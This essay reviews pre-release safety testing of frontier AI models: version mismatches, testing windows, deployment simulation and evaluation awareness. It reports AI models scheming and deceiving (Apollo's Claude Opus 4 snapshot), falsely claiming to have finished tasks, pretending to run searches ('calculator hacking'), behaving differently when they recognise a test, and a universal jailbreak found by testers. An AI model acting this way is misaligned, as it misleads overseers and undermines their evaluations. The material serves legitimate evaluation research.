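A difference in instruction following could have had a large effect, because an agent that formats its commands wrongly cannot use its tools. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, found this kind of fault when they jointly tested an early version of o1. They adjusted their prompts and gave the scaffold simple ways to recover from errors. With these changes, o1 solved 45 per cent of the Cybench hacking exercises in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 35 per cent for the best of the other models the US institute tested. The institutes warned that a version better optimised for tools might score higher.

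METR had similar trouble and estimated, in a system card passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that about 70 per cent of the failures it observed were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly. Suppose a model completes 40 tasks out of 100 and 42 of its 60 failures are spurious. Without those faults, it could have scored anywhere from 40 to 82 per cent.

Harmless tasks can show whether a helpful-only model matches the product, and they can also narrow a range like this with little effort. If the final model scores 8 points higher on them than the checkpoint, the developer can add about 8 points, plus an allowance for error, to the checkpoint's scores on the dangerous tasks. If the adjusted scores come close to a threshold, the developer should test the final model on the dangerous tasks too.

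### The o3 preview and the released o3

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, by contrast, scored lower at release than in preview on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that were easy for most people and hard for most AI models of the time. OpenAI showed the preview in December 2024 and released the product in April 2025, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, tested both. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41 per cent at its low setting and 53 per cent at medium. The preview's lower score was still almost 23 points above the released model's score at medium.

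OpenAI confirmed that the preview and the product were different models. It had trained the preview on 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not directly trained the product on it. It had also tuned the product for chat, added image input and given it less compute. Because these changed together, the scores can't show how much each difference contributed.

Because of a fault in serving, the product's high setting returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82 per cent of those right, or about 30. Its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30 per cent, if it had failed all the missing tasks, to 93 per cent, if it had solved them all. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard, partly because the tasks that came back first tended to be easier. Reporting 82 per cent as the overall score would have been misleading.

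In December, OpenAI claimed a score of more than 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, measured about 10 per cent for the released model. Gülen (2025) reports that the higher score came from what OpenAI's research chief called "aggressive test-time compute settings", and that OpenAI's own published results included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Compute may therefore account for most of the gap. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that the number of problems in FrontierMath had also changed, so the two scores come from slightly different versions of the test.

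A safety test on a prototype that is stronger than the product errs on the side of caution, at least about what customers could do with the product. The prototype's score is also a fair guide to what the developer itself can do with plenty of compute, but it misleads buyers because the product they get is weaker.

The o1 and o3 cases suggest that the choice of version can make a company's model look more capable in a demonstration, which uses the strongest version, and safer in danger tests, which use a weaker one. This can happen without bad intent, because a company naturally demonstrates its best model, while safety tests take time and have to start before the model is finished. Readers of either kind of result should still ask which version produced it.

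### The Llama 4 that people could not download

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. In the announcement, which Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, while the released model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

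The experimental version gave longer answers, with more formatting and many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Correcting for length and formatting lowered the experimental version's rank only from second to fifth, so style may not explain the whole difference. But The Decoder notes that neighbouring models often have very close scores, so a fall of 30 places may exaggerate the loss of quality.

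Meta also had many chances to get a good score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to the release. The site let some companies keep poor scores private, and did not guarantee that the ranked version was the one the public could use. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

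Like the best score from several checkpoints, the best of 27 ratings will tend to be too high even if the variants are equally good. If chance typically shifts each rating by 10 points, the highest will on average be about 20 points too high. In the usual rating formula, a model with a lead of d points wins a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its comparisons, so a 20-point lead means winning about 53 per cent. This small advantage can move a model several places where ratings are close. Testing the chosen variant again with new voters would remove this part of the error, but that helps only if the developer releases the same variant.

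Users had complained about Llama 4's uneven quality on other platforms too. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed serving software, since Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready and other companies needed several days to set them up properly. This may well explain some of the complaints, but not the fall on LMArena, where the two versions were different models.

### Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4

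A tested version can also behave worse than the version that ships. In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to look for sabotage and scheming in an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed and deceived often when deception would help it, and therefore advised against deploying it internally or externally. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming or deceiving. The advice became public in May, when Anthropic released a later version of the model with its safety report, according to Fortune (2025).

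*Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Anthropic's reply. The company had seen similar behavior in its own tests and believed the main cause was that the snapshot was far too willing to obey harmful instructions in a system prompt. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts, and Anthropic had not yet dealt with the problem when it handed over the snapshot.

This explanation is plausible and makes Apollo's result a poor guide to the released model, but it leaves the other causes open. A model that obeys almost any harmful system prompt will fail most tests that contain one, so the tests can't reveal a subtler fault until the developer has fixed the obvious one. The natural next step was for Apollo to run the same tests on the final version. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic had not asked Apollo to do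 this. Without that second result, nobody can say how much the tested and released versions differed by Apollo's measure.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave Apollo a better version to test, a representative checkpoint of the final model. Apollo compared it with an earlier checkpoint and with older models. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. A developer that relied on the GPT-5.4 result instead of testing the new model would have missed the increase.

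### Results with and without safeguards

Even with the right checkpoint, testers need to run the model with its safeguards off to measure its ability and with them on to test the product. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should report both results.

Results without safeguards estimate the harm someone could do after bypassing them. An attacker might use a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat refusals), fine-tune the model through the developer's service, or steal the weights. Results with safeguards estimate what an attacker can get from the product as it stands. Like the first estimate, this one is a lower bound, because testers will not think of every attack.

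The two results can combine in four ways. A model that has no dangerous ability and refuses dangerous requests is probably safe to release, even with open weights. A model that has no dangerous ability but does not refuse reliably may also be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before building a more capable one. A dangerous model that refuses reliably may be suitable for release through an interface the developer controls, provided that nobody can steal the weights or fine-tune the refusals away. A dangerous model that does not refuse reliably should not be released in any form until its safeguards improve.

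Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. To measure refusals, they rewrote the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a classifier judged unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75 per cent on the ability questions, but o1 complied with only 10 to 15 per cent of the unsafe requests and GPT-4o with 50 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored lower on ability, at 55 and 45 per cent.

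If 60 per cent is the highest acceptable ability, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 mainly needed protection against theft and fine-tuning. A capability test alone would not have shown this difference. The researchers say the figures are illustrative. A compliance rate of 10 per cent means four answers to 39 requests, so the true rate could easily be between 4 and 24 per cent.

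One objection is that a safety case needs only one good argument, either that the model cannot do the harm or that its safeguards reliably prevent it. Bowen and colleagues reply that the second result still helps people plan, because it indicates whether the safeguards will be good enough for the next model, or how bad things could get if they fail. A simpler reply is that either test might be wrong, and a company with both results is less exposed to an error in one of them.

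At the time, companies did not often report results both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI published detailed comparisons for o1, but Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and Anthropic reported results only from a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence. Anthropic has since begun to separate the two questions. It judged that Mythos 5, the version of Claude Fable 5 without the public safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups cause chemical or biological harm. It offered that version only to selected organisations and gave the public the version with safeguards, which is roughly what the third of Bowen's combinations calls for.

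Switching off only some of the safeguards can leave testers without a clear answer to either question. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters disabled, but the models could still refuse requests. On one set of agent tasks, they refused so often that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. When testers have no helpful-only model, they can report a range. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI scores the answers as they are, then scores them again with every refusal counted as a success. If a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right and refuses 10, the range is 70 to 80 per cent.

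### The safeguards that GPT-5.5 shipped with

The UK AI Security Institute tested both the capabilities and the safeguards of GPT-5.5. For the capability tests, OpenAI gave it a checkpoint representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer hacking tasks. The institute also attacked the safeguards against malicious hacking. After six hours of work, its experts had a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks with tools. The safeguards as tested would have done little to stop anyone with that method, so the score from the checkpoint with reduced refusals would have been the better guide to the risk.

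OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times and sent the institute a new version. That version had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the same account from the institute's perspective. OpenAI released the model on 23 April 2026.

OpenAI had other evidence. It had hired outside experts to attack the safeguards in separate campaigns, and it reports that the final launch configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that they had found and OpenAI had verified. This shows that the repairs worked against known attacks. It is weaker evidence about a new attack by people as skilled as the institute's testers, who had needed only six hours the first time. The institute had tested safeguards that OpenAI later changed, and OpenAI released the final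 safeguards without the institute's confirmation.

A wrong setting in the test version was an ordinary mistake, and a few more days would probably have been enough to correct it. A developer could prevent a repeat by delaying release until the outside tester has confirmed the final configuration.

### How long outside testers get

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Most of the testing periods that companies and testers have made public are shorter.

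Many of the published figures appear in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude Opus 4.6 compiled and a person spot-checked. The list includes advice to check the original sources, and it misattributes a finding by Charnock and colleagues. The last column of the table therefore gives the basis for each figure.

| Model | Outside tester | Time | Basis |
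|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | System card, as quoted by miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | System card and METR's report, as quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | METR's report, as quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues, citing the system card |
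| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | System card, as quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | miclchen, citing the system card |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI's system card |

SecureBio's eight days, from 2 to 9 April, included six weekdays. The longest period in the table, three weeks, is 15 business days. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before the release, which is close to the Code's figure, but it spent only three of those weeks on the evaluation. The table may not be typical of the industry, because many companies don't disclose how long their testers had. A short period also doesn't necessarily breach the Code, because "most" allows exceptions.

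Some testers get no time with a system before its release. The UK AI Security Institute was able to test Claude Mythos 5 before release but not its successor, Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Charnock and colleagues give arguments for and against short testing periods. A long test can delay a release, and the developer's staff have to supervise it throughout. The strongest argument for a short period is that a model may change a good deal in the 20 business days before release, so testers who start early may get results for a model that nobody will use, as happened with o1 and the early version of Claude Opus 4.

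Testers reply that they find only the obvious problems in a short period. With three weeks or less, they usually have no time to design new tests, build a scaffold that suits the model or repeat failed runs. Running more copies of the model does not help much, because people have to do the slow part. The two institutes that tested o1 said more time and resources could have led to clearer conclusions. According to the system card as miclchen quotes it, Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time.

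Both sides are partly right, but they are mostly describing different parts of the work. Testers need weeks to build and debug their tests, and they can do that on an early checkpoint, even a poor one. They need the final configuration only to run the finished tests, which may take days. A developer could therefore share an early checkpoint a month or more before release, then provide the release candidate for a short second round. SecureBio came close to this with GPT-5.5. It tested two checkpoints that differed slightly from the released model and planned to repeat its evaluations on the released one.

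The second round has to come before release to affect the decision, and the developer has to stop changing the system during that round. Not changing the system may be the hardest part to accept, because developers spend the last days before a launch fixing the problems found in the first round.

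## Forecasting how often the released model will misbehave

Once a developer stops changing the release candidate, testers can run it in exactly the same configuration as the product, but the test conditions may still be unrealistic. Testers tend to choose difficult or dangerous prompts, which few customers send, so the failure rate in such a test is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's test results with how its models behaved after release. The company's system cards report results on Challenging Prompts, which are real user requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The paper reports that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 5.7 per cent of these prompts in the hate category, but that hateful content appeared in only about 0.04 per cent of its replies to ChatGPT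 users. Test results and real use could also change in opposite directions. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent on the challenging prompts, while the rate in real use fell by 44 per cent.

Testers also write prompts for the problems they already know about, so they can miss new ones. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a web search. OpenAI was not tracking this behaviour at the time and later named it calculator hacking. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test.

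### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tries to avoid these problems with deployment simulation, in which it replays past user conversations with an unreleased model. The developer randomly samples messages that users recently sent to its current model and cuts off each conversation after the sampled message. The candidate model then writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product. Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the developer's list. The developer adds any important ones, finalises the graders' instructions and uses the graders to count how often each kind occurs, which gives the forecast. After release, it runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates with the forecast.

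Few safety tests include anything like the last step, which lets a developer find out that its forecast was wrong.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were mostly forbidden content, such as sexual material or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 graded the conversations, judging only the final reply.

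The conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, the company's coding product and any conversation with an attached file, so the results apply best to ordinary chat. The replay also stops after one reply, though in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The audit has passed one test on a real failure. When the researchers ran it on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, it identified calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have discovered the problem before release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations from these releases. It was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would find a rarer or subtler problem.

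### Direction and size

Before a release, a developer mainly needs to know which problems will get worse. The researchers compared the simulation with the challenging prompts on nine kinds of forbidden content across three changes of model, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54 per cent).

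Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts were for extremist content. No model had given an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so they could only predict no change. Without extremism, the simulation still did better, predicting the right direction in nine of ten cases compared with seven for the challenging prompts, but this is a modest difference in so small a sample. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed less, the simulation was right in eight and the challenging prompts in nine, so neither was much better than chance.

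The simulation also forecasts how often the released model will misbehave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that these forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

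That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. Based on the rates that Williams and colleagues list by category, the simulation's correlation for GPT-5.4 alone is about 0.88, compared with about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The researchers had chosen this no-change forecast in advance as a baseline, and the simulation did not beat it overall. They scored each forecast with a penalty of

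−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and K the number of cases found in N real replies. The penalty is larger when the forecast made the actual count less likely. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The table shows some of the categories, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate (the no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
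|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

Errors in common categories count the most under this rule, so a few rows determined the result. Without the row for fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average.

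The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Splitting the categories this way favors the simulation, because the no-change forecast is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 throughout the first group. The researchers could identify that group only after seeing the real rates, which a developer does not have before release.

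Still, a no-change forecast can never predict an increase in misbehavior. It is often accurate because rates often stay similar from one model to the next, but it fails when they change, which is when developers most need a forecast. The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as its predecessor. A developer who had relied on the old rate would have learned of the increase from users after release.

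OpenAI registered its first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulator and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts in the table are therefore blind, but OpenAI did not make them entirely before release. The March forecasts did not clearly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.13, where p is the chance of a lead at least this large if neither method were better). The final comparison gives p = 0.047, but it includes corrections the researchers made after seeing the outcomes, and they say it should not count as confirmation.

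### Errors from the environment and from the conversation mix

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, where the real rate was 21 times the predicted one. To find out why forecasts went wrong, Williams and colleagues ran a further simulation after the release. The original forecast came from GPT-5.4 answering messages that people had sent to GPT-5.2. In the new simulation, GPT-5.4 answered messages that people had sent to GPT-5.4 itself. If r(A→B) is the rate when model A answers model B's users, and r(A) is A's real rate, then

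r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right is the error from the conversation mix, because only the users' messages differ. The second is the error from the test environment, because only the surrounding software differs. The two errors can partly cancel. If the old mix inflated a failure's rate by a factor of 1.5 and the simulator halved it, the forecast would be 0.75 times the true rate, which is closer than it would be with either error alone.

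The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real product, which they have since corrected. Testers can also find this kind of configuration mismatch in a release candidate.

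OpenAI calls this good news, since engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will do. That is fair for these models, because people used them in similar ways. A model with a powerful new tool might attract quite different requests, and the researchers warn against assuming that their forecasts would still hold.

A developer can measure the environment error before the release by replaying the current model's own conversations, using the same model to generate the new responses, and comparing the simulated rates with that model's real rates. Comparing two simulated rates also removes any error that affects both equally. The direction forecasts made this kind of comparison, which may be one reason they did better than the forecasts of exact rates.

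The mix of conversations changes over time even when the model doesn't. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI also changed system prompts during those weeks, so users may not account for all the variation. The researchers had drawn conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

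### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents make the environment much harder to copy. An agent may call tools hundreds of times in one session, and each result depends on files, websites and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Connecting the unreleased model to live systems would solve this problem, but the model might then do the damage the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI instead had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses. The researchers took about 120,000 coding sessions in which the company's employees had used GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 replay the last part of each. To make the simulated responses realistic, they gave GPT-5.4 the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services.

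They then showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones.

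This result is strong, but it has two limitations. A more capable model might notice faults that a GPT-5.4 judge misses. The original session is also less useful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, which may well be how a new kind of misbehaviour begins.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With 100,000 of these conversations, the forecasts for three GPT-5-series models were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts from public data correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent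 for guessing.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full written reasoning either. When the graders could not read it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the same rate as in real use, although the models that produced the original conversations had never done it. The forecasts were much worse for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages.

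Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a judge found anything misaligned in their replies to WildChat users. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings almost matched. Sheahan and Carroll do not know why. Both methods might be measuring something that also governs serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall scores might mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is little evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

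### Whether models recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its reasoning about that possibility. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a complete conversation came from a test or from real use. They also had monitors search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and, separately, for any reasoning about graders or oversight. The figures are percentages of samples.

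| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about graders or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100 | 0 | 29.06 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |

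On traditional tests, including two private OpenAI tests that the table leaves out, the model recognised between 98.9 and 100 per cent of samples as tests. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model can be expected to recognise a maths exam, and this does little harm. Recognition matters more in the tests for scheming, where the model might behave well only because it has recognised the test. The 26.8 per cent average in that row comes almost entirely from one set of sabotage tests, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 43.7 per cent. In many of the other sets the model never mentioned a test.

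Simulated conversations look real mainly because they are real up to the last reply. Models said they suspected a test slightly less often in simulated conversations than in real ones. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because tool errors and other surprises can make a model suspect a test, and these may be less common in a simulation that does not imitate tools. If so, a simulator that never produces errors may be unrealistic.

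UK AISI also reports that every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from deployment data when asked. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activity can distinguish tests from real use, while its written reasoning rarely does. Low figures in the two reasoning columns are therefore weaker evidence than low figures in the first column.

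### Whether awareness changes behaviour

To learn whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and leave everything else alone. Abdelnabi and Salem attempted this at Microsoft with three open models in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025). They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that appeared when the model reasoned about being tested, then edited the weights to strengthen or weaken that pattern.

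Next they gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as using a document tool to forge a transcript from Stanford University, and counted how often each model used the tool. The table shows the percentages.

| Model | Unedited | Made less aware | Made more aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2 | 28.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1 | 41.8 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0 | 9.4 | 27.5 |

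With 150 tasks, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance, but several of these are much larger. Qwen3 carried out twice as many harmful tasks when the edit made it less aware that it was being tested, so an ordinary test would make it look safer than it is. The other two models became more harmful when the edit made them more aware, perhaps because they assumed their actions would have no consequences. The behaviour of the unedited models fits that explanation. QwQ, for example, carried out 70 per cent of the tasks when the tasks named an invented "Test University".

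*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), which summarises a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports a result like the one for Qwen3. Removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour. A developer can't correct a test score for awareness by a fixed amount, because even the direction of the correction depends on the model.

The effect may also depend on what the model thinks the test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave Qwen3-32B a set of 55 harmful requests that often made it mention a test. It complied 57 per cent of the time when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities, and 25 per cent when it thought the user was testing its safety. Adding a sentence that expressed either belief to the model's reasoning also changed how often it complied.

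These experiments share a weakness, which is that an edit that changes awareness may also change other things. Zhuang and Aranguri cite work in which unrelated edits suppressed awareness about as well as edits designed to do so. Telling the model that it has been deployed is not a reliable alternative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that produces a particular marker more often when its prompt mentions an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was deployed reduced the marker much less, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Realistic test material avoids both problems because testers don't have to alter the model or tell it anything.

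### Failures too rare to appear in the test

A simulation can measure only what happens in it, however realistic it is. As with the sensor's circuit boards, if the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures occur, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

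| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 per cent | 300 |
| 1 million | 0.0003 per cent | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001 per cent | 1 |

A thousand trials without a failure are compatible with 30,000 failures in 10 million conversations, though the true number could be zero. The upper bound of 30,000 assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 70 per cent, 1,000 apparently clean trials are compatible with about 43,000 failures.

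Finding a kind of failure that nobody has described takes more data, because an auditor could overlook a single example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. If a kind of failure appears 20 times on average, the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5 per cent. The researchers allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the total chance of missing any of them stays within 5 per cent. Their threshold was therefore about 20/n instead of 3/n. For 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release, the threshold was roughly 0.003 per cent, and the audit found nothing new.

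OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Missing such a failure matters if the model is helping someone with a biological weapon, though it may not matter if the failure is a minor lie.

### Making rare failures easier to count

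Asking each prompt many times can reveal more from the same number of prompts, since a model that refuses a request once may comply on another attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

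Running that many attempts takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, then corrected for the change. If the normal model gives an answer x with probability p(x) and the unsafe version gives it with probability q(x), each harmful answer from the unsafe version is weighted by p(x)/q(x). The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples.

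Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely from the normal model. The normal model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Researchers who drew 500 samples from the unsafe version would get about 250 harmful answers. The same number of samples from the normal model would most likely contain none.

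The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs the probability of every token, which is available to developers but often not to outside testers. The estimates also applied only to the exact wording of each request. Harmless rewording could change the probability of misbehavior by several orders of magnitude, so testers still need to predict how the model will respond to requests they have not tried.

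### Extrapolating to requests nobody has tried

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Anthropic for this second problem. The method estimates the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour, even if the model has not yet shown it. It then tracks how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

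The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three forms that extreme values can take under fairly general conditions. In that tail, the share of queries with a score above ψ satisfies

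log(share) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ. The forecast −log p for the worst query then shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst one in a hundred has a 0.0001 probability of producing a harmful answer, and the worst one in a thousand has a probability of 0.001. The values of −log p are 9.2 and 6.9, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by 0.75. For the worst of 10,000 queries, −log p would be about 5.2 and the probability about 0.006. For the worst of 100,000, they would be about 3.9 and 0.02. The tester could therefore expect one of those 100,000 queries to produce a harmful answer about once in every 50 attempts, even though the test might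 not have produced any.

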